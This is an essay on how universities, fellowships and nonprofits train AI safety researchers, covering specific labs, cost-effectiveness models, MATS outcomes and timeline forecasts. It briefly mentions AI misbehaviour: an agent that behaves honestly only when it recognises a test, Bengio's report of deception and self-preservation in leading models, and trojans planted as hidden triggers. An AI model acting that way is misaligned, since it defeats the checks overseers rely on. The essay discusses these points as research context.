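Samuel Bowman, who studies how computers process language, started New York University's Alignment Research Group in 2022 with about a dozen researchers. In his introductory post on NYU's website, he wrote that university labs are "mostly just labels for clusters of people within existing departments". He wanted the group's name to signal that its members would choose research that addressed the risks of very capable AI.

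The group planned experiments on how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do. One method was debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers and a person who couldn't find the answer alone decides between them. Another was "sandwiching", in which researchers pick a task where a model knows more than the participants but less than a panel of experts. The participants try to get correct answers from the unreliable model, and the experts then check how well they did. This lets researchers practice supervising superhuman systems before they exist.

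Sandwiching needs questions that only experts can answer reliably. In 2023, Bowman and others released GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts in the relevant subject scored 65%, while skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even though they could search the web and averaged over half an hour per question. The group made GPQA to study oversight, but within about a year AI companies had adopted it, mainly as a standard test of their models' scientific ability.

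Bowman first addressed other language researchers. He complained in a forum comment that academics were "increasingly turned off by clumsy, arrogant presentations" of the case for concern. His own post relied on systems his colleagues already studied, and he wrote that effective altruists had "no special claim" on the ideas. Some of the group's money still came from Open Philanthropy. In July 2026, NYU (2026) announced an unrestricted $25,000 gift from Microsoft, which had selected the group for an alliance of universities that work with its AI security testers.

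### Game theory at Carnegie Mellon

Vincent Conitzer directs the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab at Carnegie Mellon University. He and Oesterheld proposed a game theory of highly advanced AI agents in *Foundations of Cooperative AI*. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. It usually models players that resemble people or firms, but developers can copy an AI agent or run it in advance to see what it will do. Conitzer thinks these differences could prevent some familiar failures of cooperation, although they also make researchers' intuitions less reliable, as he explains in the Future of Life Institute's *Prof. Vincent Conitzer*.

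An invented example shows how running an agent in advance can help. A lender can give an AI agent $100, which the agent turns into $300. An honest agent returns half, so the lender gains $50 and the agent gains $150, while a dishonest agent keeps everything. If they deal only once and the agent cares only about money, it will keep the $300. The lender foresees this and refuses to lend, so neither gains anything.

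Now suppose the lender can pay $5 to run a copy of the agent, and then lends only if the copy is honest. Let p be the probability that the agent is honest and q the probability that the lender runs the copy. The outcome is stable when neither side can gain by changing its probability:

- lender: 50p − 100(1 − p) = 50p − 5, so p = 0.95
- agent: 150 = 300(1 − q), so q = 0.5

The lender checks half the time, and the agent is honest 95% of the time. On average the lender gains $42.50 and the agent $150. But the copy has to behave exactly like the original, so the result doesn't hold if the agent can recognize a test and act honestly only then.

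Theorists can find such problems interesting without worrying about extinction. In his talk *Game Theory and Social Choice for Cooperative AI*, Conitzer (2024) used the 2010 "flash crash" as an example, when interacting trading algorithms contributed to a sudden collapse in American share prices. He introduced himself as representing the cooperative AI "sub community". The lab's agenda paper appeared in the proceedings of AAAI, a mainstream AI conference, which is some evidence that the subject has a place in the discipline.

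The lab is well funded for a theory group. The Cooperative AI Foundation gave it $500,000 for 2021 to 2025, and the foundation's *Announcements* page mentions another $3 million from the Center on Emerging Risk Research. But *Theory for aligning multiple AIs*, an outside review, estimates that only the equivalent of ten full-time researchers work on this kind of theory.

### Safety specialists at York

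The University of York mainly wants to train more people. Its doctoral center, SAINTS, teaches students to assure the safety of AI systems for as long as the systems are in use. In industries such as aviation, where safety assurance is an established practice, engineers assemble evidence that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and a regulator decides whether to accept it. Ibrahim Habli, the center's director, said in Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Doctoral training centre for next generation of safe AI experts* that there was no need to "reinvent the wheel".

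The University of York's *PhD in Safe AI (SAINTS CDT)* describes a four-year program open to people from computer science, philosophy, law, sociology and economics. A 2025 advertisement, for example, invited lawyers to study how the law should adapt to AI. UK Research and Innovation, the national funding agency, pays for the program.

York's graduates will have to convince engineers and regulators, who already demand evidence of safety. The center's partners include NATS, which runs much of Britain's air traffic control. In the University of York's *SAINTS CDT partnership with NATS*, the company explained that its systems need approval and continual assessment. NATS and the university had already worked together for five years, so the partnership shows that York can reach an industry. It's too early to tell what the graduates will add, because the first students began in the 2024/25 academic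 year and will mostly finish in about 2028.

This approach suits AI with a defined job, such as helping air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. It is harder to apply to a chatbot that people use for almost anything, and frontier laboratories don't face a regulator like the ones in aviation. The kind of licensing law Russell wants would make York's methods much more relevant to those laboratories.

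Britain has also funded the UKRI Centre for Doctoral Training in Safe and Trusted AI, at King's College London and Imperial College London. It has a narrower technical focus, training students in symbolic AI, which represents knowledge and rules explicitly. According to its *PhD programme* page, researchers can verify such models and guarantee that solutions based on them are safe and correct. This resembles CHAI's hope for provable safety and has a similar weakness, because the most capable systems are neural networks, which don't come with explicit rules.

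### Krueger's search for wider support

David Krueger, a co-author of ARCHES, started a research group at Cambridge in 2021. In the interview *David Krueger on AI Alignment in Academia and Coordination*, he said he had no grand agenda; he had hired people who understood machine learning and cared about the problem, and wanted to "just see what happens". His seven PhD students directed their own research. According to the grant record *David Krueger*, a donor gave the group $200,000 for computing when it had fewer than two graphics processors per member. The donor hoped for a "steady pipeline" of safety researchers.

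Krueger worked with academics mainly for political reasons. He doubted that technical research could ever make alignment reliable enough, so he expected that people would have to agree not to build or deploy some systems. Such an agreement would need support well beyond the existing safety community. The clearest result of this approach is the 2023 statement on extinction risk, which he initiated and many AI professors signed.

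He then helped set up the British government's AI Safety Institute, but left in early 2024 after about six months. He told Henri Mattila in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that he couldn't continue his public outreach there and that the institute's research and testing seemed inadequate to the danger. In 2025 he founded Evitable, a nonprofit that tries to organize the public against the race to build superintelligence. He is also a professor at the University of Montreal, with a research chair under Canada's national AI strategy.

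The public is in some ways harder for a professor to persuade than a reviewer, because a good experiment can win over a reviewer, but no experiment available today could settle a disagreement about how whole societies will behave. Mattila, who is skeptical of both doomsday scenarios and government intervention, accepts strict controls on nuclear weapons, but he wanted to know how software could kill everyone before giving governments similar power over it. Krueger replied that competition would push companies and governments to hand more and more decisions to AI, until nobody could easily withdraw.

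| Group | What it tries to change | Whom it must persuade | Known funding | Result or placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | The standard model of AI | AI researchers in general | Mostly Open Philanthropy | Assistance games in the leading textbook |
| MIT | Algorithms and public policy | Researchers, companies and lawmakers | Fellowships and small grants | Casper's post at Harvard |
| NYU | Methods for supervising language models | Language researchers and companies | Open Philanthropy and Microsoft, among others | GPQA |
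| Carnegie Mellon | Game theory | Theorists and designers of AI agents | $3.5 million from two foundations | Agenda in the AAAI proceedings |
| York | Supply of safety specialists | Regulated industries | British government | Partnership with NATS |
| Krueger | Willingness to limit AI | Academics, then the public | Private grants and a Canadian research chair | 2023 statement on extinction |

### Replacing a paradigm or adding a subfield

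CHAI wants to change the paradigm of AI research, the assumptions and methods that most researchers in the field share, by replacing the assumption that the machine's objective is known. The groups at NYU and Carnegie Mellon can succeed by adding a subfield that studies its own questions, without changing how other researchers work.

A subfield needs some jobs, grants and enough people to review one another's papers. Replacing a paradigm takes much more, because most researchers have to learn new methods and rebuild their software. Each also has a reason to wait until others have switched, since reviewers and employers still reward the old skills.

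Adding a subfield seems easier. Alignment now has its own places at conferences and its own public grants. In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute announced that Britain's Alignment Project had grown from about £15 million to £27 million, with contributions from OpenAI and Microsoft. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments. Assistance games have remained a specialty over the same decade. Even Hadfield-Menell's group now works mostly on other things, although some of its work on human preferences is related.

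AI researchers have replaced a paradigm quickly before. In 2012, a neural network won an important image recognition contest with an error rate of about 15%, compared with 26% for the runner-up. Within a few years, most computer vision researchers had stopped designing the visual features their programs looked for by hand, because they could see the advantage on a test they already trusted. Assistance games are mainly meant to make AI systems cautious and deferential, which the usual tests don't measure, so CHAI has to persuade researchers to value those qualities before it can win them over with better results.

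A subfield could help with that by creating good tests of deference. If a machine built on assistance games clearly beat ordinary language models on them, researchers would have the same kind of reason to switch that they had in 2012. But growth in the subfield alone doesn't guarantee that the most capable systems will change, because the people who build them can leave alignment to the specialists.

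### Professors who moved closer to the systems

Bowman was already on sabbatical at Anthropic when he announced the NYU group. He had tenure, so he wasn't looking for job security. According to MATS's *Sam Bowman*, he is now on leave from the university and leads a research group at Anthropic on alignment and AI welfare. He made two arguments in his 2022 post that would support this move. He wrote that academic discussions often relied on older models or on ones small enough to run on university computers. He also thought it was worth helping companies' safety teams succeed, even though some of those companies might be doing the most dangerous work in the field.

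Anca Dragan, a founding investigator at CHAI, began leading AI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind in early 2024. She described her research at Berkeley and at the company as complementary, and argued that current harms and catastrophic risks often need similar technical remedies. Her academic work was on robots that infer what people want, so she brought a question central to CHAI to a frontier laboratory.

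In his post, Bowman recommended five places for empirical safety work on language models, only one of them a university group, Jacob Steinhardt's at Berkeley. In October 2024, Steinhardt and Sarah Schwettmann, a researcher from MIT, launched Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems. They wanted the tools to be open so that the public wouldn't have to rely on companies' assessments of their own models. Building and maintaining software for many users is also awkward for PhD students, who need papers of their own.

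Yoshua Bengio launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. He said the leading models were already showing signs of deception and self-preservation, and he wanted to do research away from commercial pressure. LawZero's main project is "Scientist AI", a system that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Bengio stepped down as scientific director of Mila, the Montreal AI institute he had founded, but stayed on as a professor.

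### Limits of academia, or leaders from it

These moves can be read as evidence that universities aren't good places to do the most urgent work. Tenured professors have unusual freedom to choose their research, yet these well-known ones still wanted something their universities didn't provide. Adam Gleave told Transformer that academic computer science "is not structured to support" training the largest models. But only Bowman and Dragan went to companies that train them. Steinhardt and Bengio set up organizations with no frontier model of their own, so access to models can't be the whole explanation. Krueger is a partial counterexample. He left a government body because it restricted the public outreach he could do as a professor.

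The same careers also show that universities supply leaders. All four had built reputations through their academic papers and students before taking their new roles. When DeepMind hired Dragan, she had already spent years on the problem and supervised other researchers. But Geoffrey Irving and Paul Christiano became influential in AI safety without being professors, though both had doctorates.

Both readings could be right if universities are good at producing leaders but bad at keeping them. That may do little harm to a frontier laboratory, but it hurts a center that depends on training. In the earlier illustration, a professor who trained students for fifteen years left two successors. At the same rate, a professor who stopped supervising after five years would leave about 0.7 on average, too few to sustain the subject without people from elsewhere.

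### The groups left behind

The departures don't seem to have closed any of the groups. NYU named Bowman, He He and Mengye Ren as its group's leaders in July 2026. Foresight Institute's biography *Samuel Bowman* dates his leadership to 2022–24, so his two colleagues probably run the group day to day. Mila was large enough to appoint a new scientific director, Hugo Larochelle, who had led Google's AI research in Montreal.

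Both Berkeley professors' groups continued to receive funding. Open Philanthropy funded Dragan's laboratory about a year after she joined DeepMind, and Steinhardt's group seven months after Transluce launched. Dragan also co-authored CHAI's 2025 Minecraft paper.

Grants and papers don't show how much time the students get with their professors. A supervisor with a second job may have less time to read drafts or help a student choose a thesis. But they may also know which questions matter inside companies and be able to help graduates find work there. Universities could find out which effect is larger by comparing these students' completion rates and first jobs with those of similar students whose supervisors stayed at the university full-time.

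Moves between universities can disrupt a group too. Krueger left Cambridge for Montreal in 2024, three years after starting his laboratory. Thomas Bush, one of his research assistants, had to find new supervisors to stay in safety research. He went on to a training program at MATS and then a doctorate at Oxford.

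## What a trained researcher costs and whether the work arrives in time

A student who starts a doctorate in autumn 2027 will probably finish in 2032 or 2033. A funder could get research sooner by spending the same money on a shorter program or on someone already trained. In 2023 the nonprofit Center for AI Safety commissioned models that compare these options on a common scale.

### Counting research in quality-adjusted years

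The models measure output in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is 2,000 hours of work done now by a machine learning research scientist of average ability, at peak productivity. The work must be as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness, the study of attacks like the ones on KataGo. An hour on a topic the modelers consider ten times as relevant counts ten times as much.

*Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* adds up a whole career:

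QARYs per person = E × A × ∫ h(t) r(t) p(t) d(t) s(t) dt, from now until 60 years from now

E is the value of the person's role compared with a research scientist's, and A is the person's ability compared with the average. The other five terms change over time:

- h is the share of full-time hours spent on research
- r is the relevance of the topic
- p is productivity compared with the person's peak
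- d is the time discount, which reduces the value of later work
- s is the chance that the person still works in AI

The benefit of a program is the total with the program minus the total without it. Its cost-effectiveness is that benefit divided by its cost in millions of dollars.

The modelers' simplest example is a $200,000 program for ten undergraduates who will graduate in two years. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist, and without the program would work on something irrelevant to safety. Over the remaining 58 years, each is expected to produce 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs, so the program yields 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million. This example omits the full model's time discount of 20% a year, which would reduce the result to about 2.9 QARYs per $1 million because most of those 58 years are far in the future.

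The published results cover programs for students and for people who already work in machine learning. *Cost-effectiveness of professional field-building programs for AI safety research* (2023) reports the results for the second group.

| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, ten days for high school students | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| Summer course in safety for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
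| Five years of support for one PhD student | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| One year of support for one research scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Safety workshop at NeurIPS | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Safety social event at NeurIPS | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |

The bottom row is hard to believe because it implies that one $5,200 party did as much good as 150 years of work by an average scientist. Multiplying many guests by a small guessed change in what each one studies can produce a figure like that, and nobody could detect the change by watching the guests afterward.

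### Which inputs anyone has measured

Costs and numbers of participants are the most reliable inputs because the modelers could base them on budgets and experience from recent programs. They took the other inputs from surveys of people who run such programs and from the center's own staff. The modelers say most of these estimates were second-hand guesses, made after "a short moment of thought" and then adjusted until they were consistent.

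| Input | Value used | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and participants | $350,000 for a student group | Mostly budgets and recent experience |
| Chance of reaching a research job | Varies by program | Estimates by practitioners and staff |
| Value of the role | Professor 10, scientist 1, engineer or PhD student 0.1 | Judgment |
| Ability | About 1 for undergraduates, 10 for the supported PhD student | Assumption |
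| Relevance | 10 for research on trojans, 0 for much other AI research | The center's opinion |
| Time discount | 20% a year | An argument about how fields grow |

Trojans are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model and can trigger with a particular input. A reader who thinks this topic is no more important than adversarial robustness would divide the PhD result by ten. The modelers accept that a program's final result could differ a thousandfold between two plausible opinions about relevance. Large changes to labor costs or graduates' job prospects changed the result much less.

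The center also had an interest in the results, since it ran the summer course. But the course ranked second to last, and the center had already discontinued it, so the modelers don't seem to have favored their client much. They didn't discuss the Atlas Fellowship's inputs with its main organizers, who were too busy, so the fellowship's row deserves even less weight than the others.

Arb Research's outside assessment of another program, AI Safety Camp, shows how much the result can depend on survey answers. The camp introduces people to safety research, and Arb's preferred estimate was that 7.9% of participants became safety researchers because of it. If none of the people who ignored the survey had changed careers, the figure would be 4 out of 249, or 1.6%. A comment on the assessment uses assumptions of $30,000 per new researcher and 10 QARYs from each, which gives 333 QARYs per $1 million,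 close to the result for undergraduate stipends. But with a 20% discount, an average scientist who worked on adversarial robustness forever would produce only about 4.5 QARYs, so reaching 10 would take someone well above average or a more relevant topic.

### A PhD without a career afterward

The PhD result leaves out the value of having trained a researcher, so it may understate the case for academic centers. In the model, a dollar spent on a research scientist buys almost five times as much as a dollar spent on a PhD student, but the model covers only the five years of support, when the student is a cheap and inexperienced researcher.

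The gap can be estimated from the model's weights. A student counts as 0.1 of a scientist, but the model assumes ability and relevance of 10 each, so the student produces 0.1 × 10 × 10 = 10 QARYs a year. Five years would give 50 QARYs, or about 30 after the time discount. Lower productivity early in a career and the chance of leaving AI presumably account for most of the remaining drop to 8.7.

Elsewhere in the model, someone who has finished a doctorate counts as about 0.67 of a scientist, averaged over those who become professors, scientists, engineers or none of these. If the student kept the same ability and topic after graduating, the later career would add about 98 discounted QARYs to the 30, roughly quadrupling the result and bringing the cost-effectiveness of PhD support close to that of the research scientist. The average includes the tenfold weight on professors, a crude allowance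 for the students they go on to train.

A funder shouldn't adopt the larger figure as is, because it counts the whole career as the program's effect, although many people who start a PhD in alignment would have entered the field anyway. The assumption of tenfold ability also needs explaining. One reader who ran the published code got an average ability of 1 and asked where the 10 came from. The 10 must enter the calculation somewhere, because a scientist of average ability working on a topic with relevance 10 could produce at most 10 QARYs in a year, and the published result is 84.

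### What happens to MATS fellows

MATS, the training program that employs the former CHAI student Daniel Filan, is a shorter alternative to a PhD. Its autumn 2026 fellowship lasts ten weeks. MATS pays fellows $5,000 a month and provides housing, meals, travel and $8,000 a month for computing. The stipend and computing alone come to $13,000 a month, or about $30,000 per fellow for the ten weeks. That is roughly three times the monthly cost of the PhD in the 2023 model, but for a much shorter time. According to MATS, about 75% of fellows continue into an extension of 6 to 12 months.

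While recruiting for summer 2026, MATS wrote that it had trained 446 fellows and that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security. If true, that share is much higher than most doctoral programs could claim for their own subject. Such figures come from the program's surveys of its own alumni.

The newest of these surveys, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 self-selected respondents. *Where do MATS alumni go?*, an unsigned analysis that appears to come from inside the program, gives results for 106 of them by cohort. The following totals combine the cohorts.

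| Outcome | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Published something after MATS | 68 | 64% |
| Published at a leading conference | 35 | 33% |
| Received funding after MATS | 49 | 46% |
| AI safety organization | 101 | 95% |
| Frontier laboratory | 86 | 81% |

The last two rows can't both describe where people currently work unless at least 81 of the 106 had a job that counted in both. The analysis also gives the share working at safety organizations as 50% to 80% or more, which doesn't match its own table. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*, an earlier follow-up, casts more doubt on the laboratory figure. It found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a frontier laboratory and then did, although most fellows had aimed to join one. The publication figures are easier to accept, though recent cohorts had little time to publish and the analysis counted missing answers as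 failures.

That earlier follow-up is less favorable and probably more informative. Within five months of finishing, 61% of the fellows worked full-time on AI safety and another 22% did some safety work. By December 2024, 33% were doing independent research, 22% were pursuing a PhD, 6% worked at technical safety organizations and 17% had not found a job. Independent research can be valuable, but it often means living on short grants, and counting it as a safety career gives a higher success rate than counting only jobs.

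Nobody knows how many MATS alumni would have done the same work without the program. In *MATS Alumni Impact Analysis*, which MATS published in 2024, 78% of respondents said that a publication "possibly" or "probably" wouldn't have happened without it. Only 46% of the alumni answered that survey, and "possibly" is a very weak claim. About 10% said MATS had sped up a publication by more than six months, and 14% said by one to six months. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) points out that 30% of respondents said they would have taken part without a stipend. People that committed are the most likely to have entered the field anyway.

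Selection makes the problem worse, because a program that admits about one applicant in 18 will have impressive alumni even if it teaches them nothing. According to *MATS fellow selection* (2026), about 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 cohort and MATS made about 120 offers. A language model screened out the weakest applications and scored the rest, then mentors ranked the ones they were interested in.

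But the selection is less precise than those odds suggest. Application information explained between 8% and 34% of the variation in mentors' later ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in but not how well they did afterward. Applicants just above and just below the admissions cutoff are therefore probably similar, and comparing their careers would show what the fellowship adds. CHAI would need many years of admissions to make the same comparison, but MATS has three cohorts a year.

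No program has published such a comparison. Thomas-Walters audited 17 training programs in AI safety and found that none had reported a comparison group, and only two gave the response rate of the survey behind their results. She also asked whether employers who hire a program's graduates could have hired someone equally good instead, in which case the field gains nothing from the hire. The same question applies to doctorates.

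Ryan Kidd, the chief executive of MATS, replies that the program mainly tries to speed up strong people rather than convert outsiders. That goal is coherent, but it implies a smaller benefit per person. If a fellow would eventually have entered the field anyway and produced 0.8 research years annually, entering six months sooner adds 0.4 of a research year rather than a whole career of research. At $30,000 for the stipend and computing, this would cost about $75,000 per research year, which could still be good value if research done now is much more useful than research done later.

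The two routes also overlap. MATS reported that 48% of its 63 scholars in winter 2023–24 were studying for a degree. Johannes Treutlein, the former CHAI intern who returned as a PhD student, was a MATS fellow in summer 2022 and was working at Anthropic by 2024, according to MATS. Both programs can claim to have trained him. He started work at a laboratory about two years after the fellowship, so the doctoral route doesn't always take as long as its official length.

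### Two routes from autumn 2027

An invented example can show how much timing matters. One person starts a PhD in September 2027 and produces 0.3 units of useful research a year for five years, then 1.5 units a year. Another takes a short fellowship with an extension, produces nothing for nine months and then 0.8 units a year. After t years, once the PhD is over, their totals are:

- PhD: 0.3 × 5 + 1.5 × (t − 5) = 1.5t − 6
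- short route: 0.8 × (t − 0.75) = 0.8t − 0.6

The totals are equal when 0.7t = 5.4, or after about 7.7 years, in mid-2035. The PhD student is ahead for the first 14 months because the fellow produces nothing at first. The fellow then leads for six and a half years.

Many fellows publish during their training, so assuming zero output for the first nine months is too low. The higher output after a PhD may come from the kind of person Berkeley admits rather than from the training, and the same person might have reached 1.5 units a year without a doctorate.

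Changing what the PhD student produces during and after the degree moves the date a long way.

| Units a year during the PhD | 1.2 a year afterward | 1.5 a year afterward | 2 a year afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 12.3 years (late 2039) | 9.1 years (late 2036) | 7.4 years (early 2035) |
| 0.3 | 9.8 years (mid-2037) | 7.7 years (mid-2035) | 6.6 years (spring 2034) |
| 0.6 | 6.0 years (autumn 2033) | 5.6 years (spring 2033) | 5.3 years (start of 2033) |

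If the doctorate adds nothing and both people end up producing 0.8 units a year, the PhD student never catches up. If it does raise later output, doubling what the student produces during the degree, from 0.3 to 0.6 units a year, brings the catch-up date forward by about two years. A center can influence output during the degree by giving students good problems early and letting them publish before they finish a thesis.

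Comparing the routes by when their totals cross treats a result in 2040 as equal to one in 2028. With the 20% discount from the 2023 model, the PhD is worth about 3.1 discounted units over a long career and the short route about 3.0. With a 10% discount the PhD is worth 36% more, and with 30%, which the modelers also found plausible, the short route is worth 22% more. Someone who accepts the other numbers can therefore reach either conclusion by changing the discount rate, which nobody has measured.

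### Where the forecasts fall

Three prominent dates for advanced AI are far apart on this timeline. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. As of July 26, 2026, the community forecast on the forecasting site Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032. The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, surveyed in April and May 2026, gave a median date of 2050 for artificial general intelligence, assuming it arrives before 2100.

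| Date | Event | PhD total | Short route total |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2028 | OpenAI's target | 0.15 | 0 |
| October 2032 | Metaculus forecast | 1.6 | 3.5 |
| September 2050 | Expert panel's conditional median | 28.5 | 17.8 |

If OpenAI meets its target, neither person will have done important work by that date. By the Metaculus date, one month after the PhD ends, the person who took the short route will have produced about twice as much as the PhD graduate. By 2050 the PhD graduate will be well ahead. In every case in the earlier table, the PhD graduate catches up only after October 2032, even under the assumptions most favorable to the doctorate.

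These dates refer to different things. A company's target is partly a statement of ambition, and an automated researcher might still need people to direct it. The expert panel's date is for AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, and AI could transform safety research long before it met that standard. The institute has also warned that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is underestimating progress. The panel's date is therefore weak evidence that a student has until 2050.

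### Do short timelines defeat the pathway?

People who expect very capable AI within a few years can argue against doctoral training. In their view, companies and governments will make the important decisions before new students graduate, later work will matter little or not at all, and the money could pay for research today. When a commenter on Thomas-Walters's audit suggested choosing one round of MATS fellows at random to measure the program's effect, Kidd objected that the median forecast leaves only a few years and that "every MATS cohort counts". Such a short timeline is an even stronger argument against a five-year degree. Kidd has said that a computer science PhD is one of the best options left to many applicants whom safety programs reject, but that it can be deeply unsatisfying for people who think advanced AI is near.

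Students can contribute before they graduate, however. Hadfield-Menell published the first assistance game about three years into his doctorate, and Gleave was still a student when he and his collaborators released the attack on KataGo. In the illustration, a student contributes 0.3 units a year, which is probably too low for those two and too high for many others. But a student needs a year or two to learn the subject, so someone who begins in 2027 could contribute little by the deadline if it is 2028.

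A funder with short timelines has good reason to support advanced students and postdocs while admitting fewer beginners. Someone who started in 2023 is now well into a doctorate and may finish in 2028. Stopping that person's funding would save little money and lose the most productive years. Similarly, in the 2023 model, the student group became the best of the four student programs when the discount rate was very high, because it included PhD students who were close to doing research.

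Uncertainty about timelines is a better argument for admitting new students. Suppose research stops mattering in either September 2032 or September 2047. By the 2032 date, the short route has produced 3.4 units and the PhD 1.5, so the short route leads by 1.9. By the 2047 date, the PhD leads by 8.6, with 24 units to 15.4. If every unit counts equally, the PhD is the better choice unless the chance of the earlier date is above 82%.

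But a unit of research might count for more if time is short, since fewer people will have worked on the problem before the decisions are made. If it counts five times as much in the early case, the short route is the better choice when that case has more than about a 48% chance of happening. So two people could agree on the forecasts and still disagree about PhDs because they differ on how useful one more researcher would be when time is short.

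A funder can also split its money between training routes. Closing a university program is harder to reverse than skipping a cohort of a ten-week fellowship. If programs closed and timelines turned out to be long, the field would go several years without new graduates and would have to recruit professors again before it could train any.

The field may already have more junior people than it can use. Thomas-Walters cites an estimate that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programs in 2026, while Kidd estimates the whole field at the equivalent of 2,000 to 4,000 full-time workers. The same review of hiring needs found shortages of senior mentors, experienced managers and people able to judge grants. If that is right, paying for another beginner may add little by either route.

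The supply of mentors is a better argument for universities than the number of people they train. A MATS cohort has about 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The mentors are volunteers, and Kidd considers good mentors much rarer than good fellows. Short programs can grow quickly only while someone else supplies experienced researchers. Doctoral programs can train those researchers, as can laboratories and nonprofits, but a student who starts a doctorate in 2027 won't be a senior mentor for many years.

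The last reply is about norms. Officials with a few weeks to respond to a crisis won't commission a research program. They will use existing proposals and call people they already trust, many of them professors. Critch's argument that research can make a law look feasible before anyone demands it is therefore more important when time is short. But only norms and results that exist when the crisis comes can help. This is a good reason to value what Russell and other established professors have already done and to give them time to advise governments, but it hardly supports admitting another student in 2027.

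### When AI does the research

The calculations so far are based on a trained person's output staying the same for decades. AI systems that can do research themselves could make that person much more productive, unnecessary, or first one and then the other.

For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues ran two case studies. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 unpublished research questions from NeurIPS work, so that the agents couldn't find the answers in print. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors judged the results and rejected both. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol gave a similar result.

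Two cases are too few to estimate a failure rate, since an agent that succeeds half the time would fail two independent attempts 25% of the time. The original authors had their own answers in mind, which may have made them hard to please. But they were unusually well qualified to notice a result that looked finished without answering the question, and engineering ability was evidently not enough to satisfy them.

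If AI can write code and run experiments, the skills of junior researchers who mainly do that work will lose value first. That would hurt fellowships that train people to carry out a mentor's project, as well as the large part of a PhD that consists of the same work. Researchers who can choose worthwhile questions and tell when an answer is wrong might become more valuable, at least for a while.

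An example with invented numbers shows why. An AI system produces 100 research results, 20 of them sound. An expert judges any result correctly 90% of the time, and a less experienced judge is right 70% of the time.

| Sound results out of 100 | Share of accepted results that are sound, 90% judge | Same share, 70% judge |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69% | 37% |
| 80 | 97% | 90% |

When 20 of the results are sound, the expert accepts 18 sound results and 8 bad ones. The weaker judge accepts 14 sound results and 24 bad ones, so most of what that judge approves is wrong. When the AI improves and 80 of the results are sound, the gap between the judges in the share of accepted results that are sound shrinks to seven percentage points. Good judgment is therefore most valuable while AI produces much convincing but unreliable work, and that period could be short.

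If AI doubles everyone's output from the start, the date when the PhD route overtakes the short route doesn't change. If it doubles only the output of people with a doctorate, from 1.5 to 3 units a year, the PhD route overtakes in mid-2033, almost two years earlier. If AI replaces both groups in 2031, the short route will have produced more. The first two cases are reasons to keep training people, but nobody has shown that a doctorate teaches the judgment they require better than two years at a laboratory would.

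Alignment research may need human judges for longer than other research. If an AI system designs a faster algorithm, anyone can time it, but if it proposes a way to make its successor obey people, a wrong answer could pass every available test. The system might also share the fault its proposal was supposed to remove. The people checking such proposals will need to understand them well enough to disagree with them.

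Researchers usually learn to judge results by producing many bad ones of their own and hearing why they are bad. A student who hands the experiments to an AI system may publish more papers but get less of this practice. A center could preserve some of it by having students reproduce AI-written results, look for planted errors and defend their verdicts to someone who knows the answer. It could also measure within months whether students' judgment is improving, while counting placements takes years.

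## What universities can do that laboratories and nonprofits cannot, and the reverse

A student can learn to judge alignment research at a university but may be unable to examine a model that a company hasn't released. Safety staff at frontier laboratories examine such models every day, and a few nonprofits have recently negotiated access to them. Universities have other advantages, mainly that their researchers can publish openly and choose their own questions.

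### What the direct routes claim

Safety staff at a frontier laboratory work on the model that customers will use. They can change its training, test it before release and argue for holding it back. In *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, Rai (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, on how the company makes such decisions: "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off."

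Anthropic also claims to be open to outside checks. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it wrote that it wanted to be publicly accountable but couldn't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some was commercially sensitive. It has therefore begun giving outside evaluators much deeper access.

METR says its mission is to "discover and publish evidence" about what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they pose and how well precautions work, "so the world can avoid catastrophic mistakes". It doesn't decide which models a company releases, so it has to use its evidence to persuade someone who does. METR also proposed that developers plan stronger safeguards in advance and adopt them as their models reach certain measured abilities. It says many developers have since adopted policies built on this idea.

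MIRI has mostly moved away from technical research. Until about 2022 it tried to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI without a catastrophe. It later switched to "raising an alarm" about the race to build it (MIRI, 2025). A communications team of about seven tries to convince the public, and a governance team works out how countries could halt development and has drafted an international agreement. In 2025 Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached seventh place on the *New York Times* nonfiction list.

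MIRI reports that members of Congress said the book had affected their thinking, but says it doesn't know how much action will follow. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, more than three times the yearly average of CHAI's last large grant. Its fundraising drive at the end of 2025 raised just over $1.8 million of its $6 million target, so it is no more financially secure than a university center.

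### The model OpenAI kept from its customers

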